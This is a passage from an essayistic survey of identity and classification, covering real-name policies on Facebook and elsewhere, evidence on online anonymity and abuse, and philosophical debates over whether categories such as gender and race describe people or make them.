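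Being illegible to the state can help a person hiding from conscription, but it can also do serious harm, such as preventing a parent from enrolling her daughter in school. Banégas and Cutolo (2024), in *Biometrics, Citizenship, and the Documentary State*, describe a legal identity as essential for getting an education, going to court, voting and owning property. According to World Bank surveys, about a billion people lack identity documents, almost half of them in Africa, though others dispute the figures. In 2015 the United Nations made legal identity for everyone one of its development goals.

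People often weigh the benefits of registration against its drawbacks. In *Identifying the Rich*, Bowles (2023) studied Tanzania in the 1960s, when new laws pushed people in some districts to register births. He compared people born shortly before and after the change, then compared that difference with the one in districts without the new laws. Registration made it easier to get into higher education and government jobs, but made no difference to primary schooling. It also meant paying more tax. Fewer people registered where officials collected more tax, and more did where there was a secondary school nearby. The people whom the laws persuaded to register came disproportionately from elite families.

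This is the opposite of what a reader of Scott might expect, since the rich had the most to lose from the tax collector. Bowles thinks the pattern depends on a state that can check papers at a university but not at every village school, and that faces little electoral pressure to redistribute wealth. Where a state can do more, or where welfare payments depend on papers, poorer people may have as much reason to register as richer people. His results still count against treating registration only as something officials do to people.

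Many governments now want to identify people by fingerprints or iris scans linked to a unique number. Banégas and Cutolo cite the historian Keith Breckenridge, who argues that these systems drop social categories altogether and only establish that a body is the same one recorded before. But someone still has to decide who gets a number and what it entitles them to. In Côte d'Ivoire, politicians had fought since the early 1990s over who was a "real Ivorian" with the right to vote, and new technology for identifying voters did little to settle the dispute.

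### Customers and credit scores

Companies also need to know who strangers are. Scott thinks large firms simplify and standardise as much as states do, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". According to Banégas and Cutolo, some critics of the World Bank's identity programmes believe the programmes exist mainly for profit and give poor people an identity useful mostly for financial transactions. On this view, the programmes do more to sort people by creditworthiness than to include them as citizens.

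The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy took up the comparison in *Seeing Like a Market* (2017). They argue that firms now collect as much data about people as they can, whether or not they have a use for it yet, and turn it into scores for risk, taste or worth. A good score works like a form of capital, because it gets its owner better terms from one company after another. People with similar scores end up with similar chances in life, even if they do not think of themselves as a group. Fourcade and Healy also expect people to see these results as deserved, since the scores are based on what each person has done.

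A tax office benefits from putting everyone on the same form, while a lender can benefit from any difference that helps predict who will repay. The lender therefore has reason to keep adding categories, and it can change them without passing a law. Scott compares officials to highway patrolmen in mirrored sunglasses, who can see out while nobody can see in. The comparison fits lenders at least as well, because a borrower can often get a copy of her credit file but will rarely get the formula that turns it into a score.

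## What counts as a real name

A real-name policy requires users to register with, or appear under, a name that a platform or a state accepts as genuine. Unlike the Spanish governor of the Philippines and the Turkish parliament, Google and Facebook could not order people to take new names. When they began to demand real names, they therefore had to decide which of their users' existing names would count.

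"Real name" has at least four meanings in these disputes. A legal name is the one on a person's official documents. An everyday name is the one she uses for herself, and a recognised name is the one other people know her by. Everyday and recognised names usually match, but when a woman goes back to her maiden name after a divorce, her colleagues may still use her married name. The fourth is the name the software accepts, which for Suryani was her one name typed twice.

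Facebook's statements mixed these meanings. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2015 that a real name was "whatever you go by and what your friends call you", which covers the everyday name and the recognised one. At about the same time, the site's help page told users to choose the name their friends called them "and as our acceptable identification forms would show", which adds the legal name. Most people would not notice the difference, because for them one name meets all these conditions. But a drag performer whose friends use her stage name has a recognised name that does not appear on her documents, and Facebook had to decide whether that name or her legal one counted.

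### What name fields assume

Software can't verify what a woman's friends call her, so it checks whether the name she enters looks like a name. Designers have to decide what names look like, and the fields they build often rely on the assumptions in this table.

| Assumption | Names that break it |
|---|---|
| A name has two parts | Many Javanese people have a single name. Many Tamils have no surname and put a parent's initial before their own name. In the Mariana Islands, a Chamorro person's middle name is usually the mother's maiden name, which can be as long as De Leon Guerrero. |
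| The given name comes first | Chinese, Korean and Hungarian names begin with the family name. |
| A name uses one script | Some Cherokee people write their names in the Cherokee syllabary and also have a version in Latin letters. |
| A name contains no repeated or ordinary words | Welsh families have called their sons Evan Evans and William Williams. Lakota surnames include Thunder Horse and Brown Eyes. |
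| A name stays the same for life | People change their names when they marry, divorce or change gender. |

Designers use such rules because they catch people who type nonsense, and because staff can't look for fake accounts one by one when there are as many as the 83 million or more that Facebook estimated it had in August 2012. But rules about how a name looks can reject real names and accept false ones. For *How White Separatists Disable Native American Facebook Accounts*, Bogado (2015) talked to 42 Native Americans about their experiences with Facebook. When Dezbah Bahee, who is Navajo, tried to sign up with the first name on her birth certificate, the program rejected it as a nickname, but it let her join as Dezzie, which is a nickname. More than a dozen others had given up on using their own names. Most of them now used ordinary English names, such as James Johnson, and they said Facebook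 had never disabled those accounts.

### How Facebook enforced its policy

Facebook began as a student directory, and at first people could join only with a university email address. Since a student usually had just one, the university had in effect checked the names already. After Facebook opened to everyone, it had to do the checking itself. By 2015 the process went roughly as follows:

1. When someone signed up or changed her name, software examined the form of the name. It refused names with too many words, unusual capitals, repeated characters or characters from several languages.
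2. Any user could report another user's name as fake, with little need to explain why.
3. Facebook asked the reported user for proof of identity. Some users had seven days to answer, while others found their accounts already locked.
4. The user sent a copy of a government identity document, or of two other papers such as a bank statement and a library card, and an employee reviewed them.
5. Facebook either restored the account, sometimes under the name in the papers instead of the one the user had chosen, or kept it closed.

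It is less clear whether software also searched existing accounts for suspicious names. A Facebook spokesperson told Bogado that the company relied on user reports and did not look for offenders itself. In 2015, an automated message from Facebook told Sands Fish, an MIT graduate student, to prove that his unusual name was his legal one. A friend of his, writing for Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, blamed software, though Facebook could also have sent the message after a user's report. Ten years earlier, Zuckerberg had described a program that gave each profile a "percentage of realness" and removed those that scored too low, so the company had at least tried such methods.

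### Who lost their accounts

If accounts were flagged mainly through reports from other users, people with enemies were especially likely to lose theirs. The cases that became public fit this pattern.

In September 2014 Facebook locked out a number of drag performers, including Sister Roma and Lil Miss Hot Mess, after other users reported their names. Press reports traced the complaints to a single person. The performers called the policy discriminatory. According to Jacobin's *A People’s Facebook* (2015), they argued that their names were part of who they were and that many gay and transgender people would be in danger under their legal names. On 1 October Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, apologised. He said the company had never required legal names, only "the authentic name they use in real life". In the following months, Jacobin reports, Facebook replaced "real" with "authentic"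 in its policy, accepted more kinds of proof, such as bus cards and yearbook photos, and gave people more time. The company did not yet make it harder to report someone.

In early 2015 Facebook disabled the account of Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota writer. She sent the documents it asked for and waited nearly a week, until her story reached the news. On a Facebook page of Pioneer Little Europe, a white separatist group, Bogado found a user called Pale Horse boasting about targeting her. Many Lakota surnames have been official since the renaming under the allotment policy. Shirley Thunder Horse had an account under the Lakota form of her name, Tasunke Wakinyan. When she tried to switch to the English form on her birth certificate, Facebook rejected it as fake.

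Identity documents did not always help. Chase Iron Eyes, a tribal lawyer who had organised protests against Pioneer Little Europe, lost his Facebook account in 2014. He suspected the group was responsible but could not prove it. He twice sent Facebook his Standing Rock Sioux identity card, which North Dakota accepts from voters, but the company wanted one issued by the state. Facebook also rejected the surname of Lance Browneyes, an Oglala Lakota artist, but accepted "Brown". He appeared as Lance Brown for two days, until he threatened to sue.

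In July 2015 a politician in the Indian state of Kerala proposed banning women from wearing jeans. Preetha G, a feminist writer with 27,000 followers, used Facebook to organise opposition, and other users began to harass her. Someone, perhaps one of the harassers, then reported her name, and Facebook locked her out without warning. While she could not answer, a page called "Preetha the Prostitute" appeared with doctored pictures of her, and commenters on another page threatened to hurt her son. Women who defended her had similar experiences.

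Preetha had not broken the rule. In everyday life she leaves out her surname because it shows her caste. But when she sent in her identity document, Facebook restored the account with her full name on it, where her attackers could see it. It took three weeks, and phone calls between Facebook staff and members of Global Voices, to change the name back. The Global Voices writer later learned that Facebook did not consider recent interactions between the person reporting and the person reported.

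Lone Hill and Browneyes were using their legal names, so Facebook misapplied its own rule to them, and reviewers who knew more about Lakota names could have avoided the mistake. In Preetha's case the check itself did harm, because the rule was about her everyday name but Facebook relied on a document that recorded her legal name.

In December 2015 Facebook announced changes that addressed some of these problems. People who reported a name would have to explain why. Users could describe special circumstances, such as being transgender or being a victim of stalking, and could see and approve a name before Facebook displayed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected that the most vulnerable users would now have to give the company intimate details of their lives.

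The current rule, in Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation*, requires each person on Facebook to have one account, under "the name they go by in everyday life". Meta promises to seek more information before it restricts an account over a name, and it lets people add extra profiles for other parts of their lives. But it still counts repeated or significant name changes as a possible sign of deception. Angel White Eyes, whom Bogado also interviewed, lost her account in about 2010 after switching to her middle name and back within two weeks. Someone who changes their name during a gender transition could look just as suspicious.

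Google had already tried a similar rule and dropped it. When it opened its social network, Google+, in June 2011, it told people to use the name their friends, family or co-workers usually called them. Within weeks it was suspending people for nicknames, single names and names in mixed scripts, and it briefly removed the actor William Shatner. The engineer Limor Fried lost her account because it included "LadyAda", the name many people know her by. Critics called the dispute the "nymwars", after "pseudonym". Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, said the company meant Google+ to be an identity service more than a social network, and that other planned products would depend on it. Google promised to accept "established" pseudonyms in January 2012, and in July 2014, two months before Facebook locked out the drag performers, it removed all restrictions on names.

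### What Facebook meant by "authentic"

Oliver Haimson and Anna Lauren Hoffmann examined Facebook's idea of authenticity in a 2016 analysis. They used an archive of Zuckerberg's public remarks from 2004 to 2014 and focused on roughly 10,000 words that dealt with identity. They also recorded themselves going through Facebook's pages, first as a reported user and then as a user reporting someone else. More than six months after they filed them, Facebook had not answered the reports.

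Haimson and Hoffmann concluded that Zuckerberg thought of identity as something like a directory entry. He contrasted Facebook's "real identity" with Twitter, which let people use any name and which he thought was more about self-expression. He also connected real names with safety, because people on Facebook know whom they are dealing with and can look one another up. Haimson and Hoffmann point out that a woman hiding from a violent partner is safer if he cannot look her up. They therefore thought that many of Facebook's troubles over names came from its idea of safety, and that more careful reviewers would not have solved them. They also found it paradoxical that a transgender woman whose documents carry her old name may have to show a name she considers false to count as authentic.

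Their point about safety is the strongest, and it does not depend on their broader view that nobody has a single true self. Their word counts are weaker evidence. Facebook's page about names in other languages used "authentic" five times in 131 words, which they suggest may reflect an assumption that non-Western users are more likely to give false names. But a page that explains which names are authentic is bound to repeat the word. They also did not count how many people the policy harmed or how many it protected from impostors, and both numbers would matter to anyone deciding whether to keep it.

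### Whether real names prevent abuse

Facebook defended its policy mainly by arguing that real names make people more accountable. Its spokesperson told Bogado that they also help the company find accounts that exist for harassment, fraud or impersonation. The Global Voices writer thought the policy was more about business, since advertisers value data about real people. The policy could easily serve both purposes.

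Accountability might make people behave better in two ways. One is that readers know who they are, which requires them to show their names. The other is that the police or a victim's lawyer could find them, which only requires them to give their name to the site, or to a company that checks it. They can then post under any name they like.

In one analysis of online comments, 53.3 per cent of anonymous comments and 28.7 per cent of those under real names contained hateful or aggressive language. This does not show that using real names reduces abuse, because people who want to be abusive may choose to be anonymous. York's list also includes J. Nathan Matias's work on the "real name fallacy", the belief that real names by themselves make discussion civil.

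South Korea's government required people to give their real names to certain websites before posting, though other readers did not see the names. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* traces the policy to a 2004 change in election law, which required people to enter their national registration numbers before posting on election-related sites. Incumbent politicians worried that unregulated online speech might hurt their chances. In 2007, after several incidents in which anonymous posters had exposed or viciously attacked people, the government extended the checks to other large websites. Operators usually confirmed a user's name and registration number through a credit rating agency. The rule covered 35 sites in 2007 and 167 in 2010, after the government had extended it to every site with more than 100,000 users a day.

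The law gave researchers a natural experiment, a change they did not arrange but whose effects they could study. Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* is one of the studies that used it. The measured effects were modest. Poynter (2012) reports that the Korean communications regulator found a fall of only 0.9 per cent in malicious comments. It also quotes researchers who compared comments on two websites from 2005 to 2010 and found a significant fall overall but no significant change in how particular users behaved. That pattern could arise if the rudest people posted less or moved to other sites, rather than becoming more polite.

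On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck the law down. The regulator had argued that the law did not restrict anonymous speech, because the public never saw users' names. The court replied that freedom of expression includes the right to speak without disclosing one's identity to anyone, including the website. It accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim, but thought the police could usually trace offenders by their IP addresses and sites could remove harmful posts. It noted that the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in abusive posts. Users could also move to foreign sites, while foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all.

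The court also worried about leaks. Sites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down, so they could hold them indefinitely if the post stayed up, and in 2011 hackers had obtained the registration numbers of 35 million people. Ten years after the ruling, the court upheld, by five votes to four, required name checks on message boards run by public institutions. Choi reports that the judges thought these boards should be treated differently from ordinary forums.

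Evidence from China is more favorable to having users register their real names with platforms. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares the country's two most popular investment platforms, which introduced real-name checks at different times after the Cybersecurity Law. Information quality improved significantly more on the platform that had adopted the checks than on the one that had not. This suggests that registering a name can make people more careful about what they post, although bad investment advice is a different problem from abuse.

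Whether a name is shown publicly is a separate question from whether it is real. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 German petitions on the website openPetition between 2010 and 2013. The site asked everyone who signed for a real name and address, then let them choose whether other users would see the name. About 29 per cent of commenters hid theirs. The study measured aggressive language with a list of 1,481 words, and about a fifth of the comments contained at least one of them.

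People who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than people who hid them, even among commenters on the same petition. The gap was widest when a petition was controversial, when the press had reported a scandal, or when commenters wrote about fairness. Rost and colleagues argue that people who attack a politician or a company often believe they are defending a moral standard, so they see no reason to hide their names, and that a complaint carries more weight with a name on it.

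The effect was small, a difference of 0.02 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, and they say their design cannot show cause and effect. The angriest people may have been the most eager to be seen. Commenters on a petition are mostly among allies, so their comments are a poor guide to what someone would write on a stranger's page. The count would also treat "disgusting" in a complaint about deportations as aggression. Neither the petitions nor the Korean law tested a rule like Facebook's, which makes everyone on a site show a name. But the petitions make it hard to believe that people are abusive online mainly because they are anonymous.

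### The German debate

In Germany, the argument has been partly about whether users must show their real names to other people or only give them to the platform. In January 2022, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook could not ban pseudonyms for users who had joined before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018. German law at the time required online services to allow pseudonyms where this was feasible and reasonable. The court thought Facebook could reasonably ask users for their real names at registration, but could not make them use those names in front of others. The Korean judges had also objected to making users give websites their real names, though they were considering a duty the state imposed on websites rather than a company's own terms.

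In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called for real names online. According to heise online's *Demolition ball for freedom of speech*, he argued that anyone who criticises the country or its society should do so openly, under their own identity, to restore decency to public debate. Markus Söder, who leads the Bavarian conservatives, supported him, as did Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, who saw real names as a defence against troll factories and AI-generated disinformation. In the same month, Hallam and Connor (2026) reported in *Germany news* that Merz sympathised with a minimum age of 16 on social media, which a regional branch of his party wanted to combine with compulsory age checks.

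Merz's critics included members of his own coalition. Stefanie Hubig, the Social Democratic justice minister, said anonymity online had to remain possible in principle, and her party colleague Johannes Schätzl mentioned whistleblowers and people in personal crises. Manuel Atug, a security consultant, argued that criminals would ignore the rule and that the police already fail to pursue many offences that people commit under their own names. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, blamed the platforms' recommendation algorithms for rewarding hatred.

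heise online also cites two figures against Merz. A Swiss study found that 5 per cent of users wrote 78 per cent of hate comments, and an analysis of Twitter in 2021 found that 99 per cent of the authors of hateful messages were identifiable. The Swiss figure shows that a few people write most of the abuse, which says little about whether their names were visible. The Twitter figure is more relevant, but being identifiable to a company is not the same as posting under one's own name. It counts against making people lodge more information than they already do, and leaves open whether showing names would help.

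The Social Democrats prefer a third arrangement, in which people prove to a platform that they are real without revealing their whole identity to everyone. A European digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials, should make this possible from 2027. This would hinder automated accounts, one of Mehring's concerns. It would do less about a troll factory that employs real people, unless the platform also limited how many accounts each of them could open. It would not satisfy Merz, because a real person could still insult others under an invented name. Anyone without the official papers needed for the wallet would be unable to prove to a platform that they were a person.

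Public opinion leans towards Merz's position. *Verbot Sozialer Medien für Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026) reports a survey of 2,500 internet users in Germany, which the Bavarian research institute bidt commissioned in April. A majority favoured compulsory real names on social media, and 19 per cent were against. Support was 57 per cent among social media users and 63 per cent among non-users. It was lowest among users aged 16 to 29, at 47 per cent. When bidt published the results in July, real names were still a proposal, often discussed alongside a ban on social media for children.

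The respondents' reasons support different rules. The advantage they agreed with most often, at 71 per cent, was that real names would make it easier to report and prosecute crimes, which would only require people to lodge a name. The disadvantage they agreed with most often, at 59 per cent, was that strangers could identify children more easily, which would happen only if people had to show their names. A law that required only lodging would avoid that disadvantage, but it would create the kind of identity records that hackers stole in South Korea.

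## Whether categories describe people or make them

A surname that a medieval clerk made up to identify someone on a tax roll could become the family's real name within a few generations. Philosophers disagree about whether categories such as "autistic", "woman" and "Black" came about in a similar way or describe differences between people that would exist whatever anyone called them.

Sally Haslanger (2020), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, notes that the question "What is X?" can ask for several things. Someone who points at an insect and asks what it is probably wants the name of its species. If the answer is "a silverfish", she may then ask what a silverfish is, and entomologists can tell her. Entomologists don't make an insect a silverfish by agreeing that it is one, but laws and officials do make a person a citizen by treating them as one. Philosophers call categories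 like "citizen" social kinds because membership depends on social practices. Much of the argument about race and gender is over whether they are more like "silverfish" or "citizen".

### New ways to be a person

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking thought that some categories of people change because experts study them. Experts describe a kind of person, the people in question react to the description, and the experts then have to revise it. He called this the looping effect. Sometimes, he argued, it produces a kind of person that did not exist before, and he called that "making up people". His main example, in the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, is the psychiatric diagnosis of multiple personality:

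1. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, after some striking cases like ones that doctors had described a century earlier and mostly forgotten.
2. The diagnosis caused a sensation, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms. At first a patient had two or three personalities.
3. Within a decade the average was 17. Having many personalities became a standard symptom, and therapists made it part of the treatment to draw out more.
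4. Psychiatrists looked for a cause and settled on sexual abuse in early childhood, which the patient had forgotten. Patients who learned this then recovered memories of abuse.
5. Television talk shows spread the theory. In 1986 Hacking had written that there could never be bars for "splits" as there were gay bars, and in 1991 he went to one.
6. Psychiatrists renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting a set of wholly distinct personalities. Patients stopped having them.

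Believers in the multiple personality diagnosis say that people had the condition in 1955 but nobody had noticed. Sceptics say that nobody had it even in 1985. Hacking thought both could accept the more modest claim that in 1985 this was a way to live and to understand oneself, and in 1955 it was not. He said the same about high-functioning autism, although he thought it absurd to suggest that no such people existed in 1950. Adults without a diagnosis could recognise themselves in autistic people only after doctors had diagnosed children as autistic and some of those children had grown up and learned to manage. A category can therefore describe people who were there all along and still change how they live.

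Government forms, like psychiatry, can have this effect. In *Hacking and Human Kinds*, Lambert cites Hacking's account of nineteenth-century officials who classified the motives for suicides and helped create some of the customs around suicide, such as leaving a note.

Rachel Cooper and other philosophers have objected that classification can change other things as well as people. Farmers class some cows as good milkers and breed from them, which changes what dairy cows are like. Doctors class a bacterium as dangerous and attack it with antibiotics, and the survivors are resistant, so the description of the bacterium has to be revised. Hacking answered that bacteria respond to what people do to them without knowing how people classify them. This is true, but the people in his own cases do not always know the category either. A small child in behavioural therapy for autism may change a good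 deal without having heard of autism. People, unlike cows, can take over the description of themselves. Hacking's best example is homosexuality, which doctors treated as a medical condition from the late nineteenth century until gay people took back control of the category.

### What makes someone a woman

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, proposed definitions that would be useful for fighting sexism and racism, whether or not they matched ordinary speech. On her account, a woman is someone whom others systematically subordinate, economically, legally or in some other way, because of real or imagined bodily features taken as signs of a female role in reproduction. Men are people whom others privilege for the corresponding reason. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), she was trying to solve two problems. Women's lives vary so much between times and places that it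 is hard to find anything social they all share, and any definition risks treating some females as better examples of a woman than others. Her solution was to define women by a shared social position, which can take a different form in each society.

Under this definition, a queen whom nobody subordinates would not be a woman. Haslanger accepted this, and hoped for a future with females but no women in her sense. Katharine Jenkins raised a more damaging objection in the journal *Ethics*. If people take a trans woman for a man, they do not subordinate her because of supposed female features, so the definition leaves her out. Jennifer Saul argued that the definitions were neither faithful to what the words mean nor politically useful. In her reply, Haslanger conceded that she had been "confused and confusing" about whether she was analysing existing concepts or proposing new ones.

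Other philosophers ground the category in biological sex. Alex Byrne argues in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020) that "woman", like "mare" or "vixen", is a word for the adult female of a species. On this view, a woman's clothes, behaviour and treatment have no bearing on whether she is a woman, so people who hold it can reject every stereotype about women, and many do. They also say that sexism is mostly the mistreatment of females, and that doctors and sports officials need a word for them. The view excludes trans women, which its defenders regard as correct. Talia Bettcher argues that "woman" already has a settled use in trans communities that includes trans women, and she denies that the use that excludes them has any better claim to be the real one.

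Jenkins thinks feminists need two concepts, one for people whom society classes as women and one for people with a female gender identity. She compares this identity to an internal map suited to guiding someone whom society classes as a woman through her life, so that she isn't saying only that a woman is anyone who identifies as a woman. A woman who feels that the rule about shaving one's legs is aimed at her has such a map, even if she ignores the rule. Elizabeth Barnes objects that some women with severe cognitive disabilities may have no gender identity. If so, a definition based on identity would leave out women whom Haslanger's and Byrne's definitions both include.

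In *Categories We Live By* (2018), the philosopher Ásta argues that other people confer gender, race and other social categories on a person, much as an umpire's call makes a pitch a strike. They are trying to track a feature they care about, such as being female, but the person only has to seem to have it, just as a call stands even if the umpire misjudged where the ball went. The resulting status consists of what the person can and cannot do in that setting, and it can change from one setting to another. Ásta cites the artist Guillermo Gómez-Peña, whom people in San Francisco took for an Argentine tourist in Chinatown and an older gay man in the Castro.

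Ásta's account explains well how someone can be put in a category by mistake and still have to live with it. It also implies that if everyone in an office takes a trans woman for a man, she has a man's status there. Ásta can say that this status differs from the one she identifies with, but on this account it is still a fact about her that the office created. Another objection is that some social categories exist without anyone conferring them. A man can belong to an economic class without anyone, including himself, noticing.

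### Whether there are races

Hardly any philosopher now defends the old theory that each race has an inherited essence that fixes its members' character and abilities. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, race is instead.

Kwame Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack argue that races do not exist. Appiah wrote that "there are no races", because nothing in the world could do everything people expect race to do. Zack argues that people are wrong to assume science supports their racial categories, because skin colour, hair and other visible traits vary gradually and largely independently of one another, and no gene marks a race. Neither denies that racism exists. People can be persecuted under a category that fits no one, as they were when courts executed people for witchcraft.

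Michael Hardimon, in *Rethinking Race* (2017), keeps a much more limited idea of race. He defines a race as a group that differs from others in its pattern of visible features, shares an ancestry, and comes from a particular part of the world. He holds that races in this sense are biologically real, but that nothing follows about anyone's intelligence or worth. Races defined this narrowly explain little about people's lives.

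Quayshawn Spencer argues from genetic evidence that American race terms, as the government uses them, refer to five groups from a 2002 study. Noah Rosenberg and colleagues used a program to sort 1,056 people from 52 populations by their DNA alone. When they set it to find five groups, these roughly matched Africa, East Asia, Oceania, the Americas, and Europe together with western and southern Asia. Critics reply that the researchers chose the number five, and that with six the program split off the Kalash, a small people in Pakistan. Only 3 to 5 per cent of the genetic variation lay between the major groups. The match with American usage is also loose, since American forms class Pakistanis as Asian, while the program grouped them with Europeans.

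Social constructionists think that races exist but that societies made them. Haslanger defines races much as she defines gender, as groups that are privileged or subordinated because of bodily features taken as signs of ancestry in a particular region. On this definition, races would no longer exist if the hierarchy ended. Chike Jeffers disagrees, because he thinks races are also ways of life, which people could value and keep after racism had ended. Haslanger (2013) lists other competing views, including those of Philip Kitcher and Robin Andreasen, who hold that race is both biological and social, and Joshua Glasgow, who holds that it is neither.

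Part of this dispute is about whether the word "race" implies an essence, and Hardimon and Appiah could disagree about that while agreeing on every fact about human ancestry. But the choice of definition affects how people are classified. Suryani, who has a Javanese mother and a Black American father, has ancestors in two of Hardimon's races. Rosenberg's program would assign her partial membership in two groups. For Haslanger, her race depends on how the people around her treat her.

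### When the recorded race changes

If a person's race depends on how others see her, we should be able to observe it changing. In *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (2012), Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner looked for such changes in a survey that has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979, when they were aged 14 to 22. Until 1998 interviewers ended nearly every interview by recording the person's race as black, white or other, with no special instructions. Saperstein and Penner found that 6 per cent of these records differed from the one in the previous survey, and that 20 per cent of people had at least one change. A third of those people had only one record that didn't match the others, but 30 per cent had five or more such records. Interviewers also recorded sex, and only 0.27 per cent of those records changed between surveys, so carelessness probably doesn't explain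 all the changes in race.

Saperstein and Penner's bolder claim was that hardship makes people look less white. Among people whose race had previously been recorded the same way, those who had ever been poor had about 30 per cent lower odds of an interviewer recording them as white. Their model gave a married father of 29 whom the last interviewer had recorded as white a 96 per cent chance of being recorded as white again. The chance was 85 per cent if he was no longer married and had been in prison, out of work for months and poor. They concluded that this helps to preserve inequality, because some people come to count as white when they succeed or as black when they fail.

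Richard Alba, Noura Insolera and Scarlett Lindeman replied that the changes were mostly confined to Hispanic and mixed-race people. The figures support them on Hispanic people. Saperstein and Penner (2016) report in *Still Searching for a True Race?* that 87 per cent of people who had given a Hispanic origin in 1979 had at least one discrepant record, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else. The interviewers had no "Hispanic" option, so they recorded many of these people sometimes as white and sometimes as other. People who reported multiracial origins were no more likely than others to have a discrepant record.

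Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon argued that random mistakes could produce the link between hardship and changes in recorded race. The sociologist Aaron Gullickson, a friend of Saperstein and Penner who has also written with Saperstein, showed how in *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*. He invented a population in which nobody's race changes. A tenth of the people belong to a disadvantaged group with twice the unemployment rate of the rest, and 1 per cent of the records at each survey are wrong. Because the majority is so much larger, most people who seem to leave the disadvantaged group are members of the majority whose first record was wrong. They have the majority's lower unemployment rate, so it looks as if having a job changed their race. The illusion disappears if each person is compared only with herself at another time.

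Saperstein and Penner objected that Kramer and his colleagues had put random errors into only one of the two race records they compared. When Saperstein and Penner put errors into both, the false effects on how people identified themselves were mostly much smaller than those in the actual data. In the interviewers' records, however, random errors alone produced an average association of 0.33 between unemployment and being recorded as black, on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.32 in the actual data. Comparing each person only with herself also weakened the findings. The estimated effect of long-term unemployment on the chance of a "white" record shrank from a drop of 2.7 percentage points to a drop of 0.2, which could easily be chance. Saperstein and Penner say that most of these tests had too little data to detect small effects.

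Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, examined the 620 people in the survey who were interviewed at least once in jail or prison. For 61 of them, the share of records listing them as "white" fell during those years, and for another 61 it rose by almost the same amount.

Saperstein and Penner's best evidence comes from an experiment they ran with the psychologist Jonathan Freeman and others. Participants classified faces as black or white, and their answers for the same faces differed depending on whether the clothes were a business suit or a janitor's overalls. Even when participants chose "white" for a face above overalls, their mouse moved closer to the "black" button on the way. The experiment is good evidence that signs of status affect how people see race. The survey shows that official-looking records of a person's race are often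 unstable, especially for Hispanic people, but it is weak evidence that losing a job changes the race an interviewer records.

Gullickson also questions the word "error". An interviewer who meant "other" but ticked "white" made a mistake, but one who saw a Cuban man as white that year was wrong only if the man has a true race that the record should have matched. The philosophers disagree about whether anyone has a true race.

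### Constructed, arbitrary, and so dispensable

A common argument holds that race is constructed, therefore arbitrary, and therefore something people should stop using. Money is a good test of this argument because it is clearly constructed. On John Searle's account, a piece of paper is money because people collectively accept a rule that it counts as money.

"Arbitrary" can mean that something could have been different. Money is arbitrary in that sense, since people have also used shells and silver. The word can also mean that there is no good reason for something, which is not true of money, because people need some way to pay one another. The argument shows only that categories are arbitrary in the first sense, but its conclusion depends on the second. Nor does it follow that something arbitrary should be dropped. Which side of the road people drive on is arbitrary, but dropping the rule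 would kill people. Citizenship is a harder case, since it can give two babies born a mile apart very different lives. But a government that took away someone's citizenship on the grounds that it was only a construction would leave that person as badly off as the Rohingya, most of whom are stateless.

A better argument against racial classification is that it divides people needlessly and creates boundaries that would not otherwise exist. Saperstein and Penner mention the campaigner Ward Connerly among those who make this argument. It concerns the effects of classifying people, so it would count just as much against a natural category. Saperstein and Penner reply that race affects people's chances in life whether or not anyone's race is fixed, so researchers who ignored it would miss those effects.

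### Wronged by a category

A category can be objectionable for its harmful effects, but Jenkins (2020) argues in *Ontic Injustice* that people can also be wronged simply by being made members of it. Belonging to a social kind means, at least partly, being subject to certain constraints and enablements, which limit or expand what a person can do. If these violate what she is owed as a human being, making her a member is an injustice whatever happens to her afterwards. Jenkins calls this ontic injustice, from the Greek for "being".

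English law once held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Jenkins cites a statement John Stuart Mill wrote in 1851, before he married Harriet Taylor, protesting against the powers the law would give him over her and promising never to use them. On Jenkins's view, Taylor suffered an injustice even if Mill kept his word, because the law had made her someone whose safety depended on her husband's promise.

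This differs from the complaints of Khetrabasi Pradhan, who was put in the wrong category, and of the Rohingya strikers, who objected to the categories themselves. A slave may be listed correctly in her owner's ledger, and a more detailed ledger would not help her. The remedy is to change what membership in the category allows others to do. For "wife" that meant reforming marriage, and for "slave" it means abolishing the category.

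Behrendt argues in *When and Why Is Social Kind Membership Morally Wrong?* (2025) that Jenkins has not explained how to tell which categories are unjust. If the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick was right that people have a right to keep whatever they have fairly acquired, then "taxpayer" is an ontic injustice too. Behrendt also doubts that one can first list what people are owed and then check each category against the list, since some of what people owe one another comes from the categories themselves. For example, what makes someone a good father has changed along with fatherhood.

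The taxpayer example shows that the idea of ontic injustice cannot settle disputes between people with different views of rights, and Jenkins agrees that it needs a separate account of what people are owed. The idea still helps identify where the wrong in a complaint lies. Florida's race code 3 gives nobody much power over Suryani, so it is hard to find an ontic injustice in the voter file. If shopkeepers in her town treat everyone they take to be Black as a likely thief, Jenkins could find an ontic injustice there, and it would remain even if Florida deleted the race column.

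## Race in government records

Deleting the race column from Florida's voter file would probably change little in Suryani's life. Under apartheid, the system of enforced racial separation that began in South Africa in 1948, a person's race in the population register determined where she could live, which schools she could attend, what work she could do and whom she could marry. Bowker and Star devote a chapter to how officials decided which race to record.

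### Deciding race under apartheid

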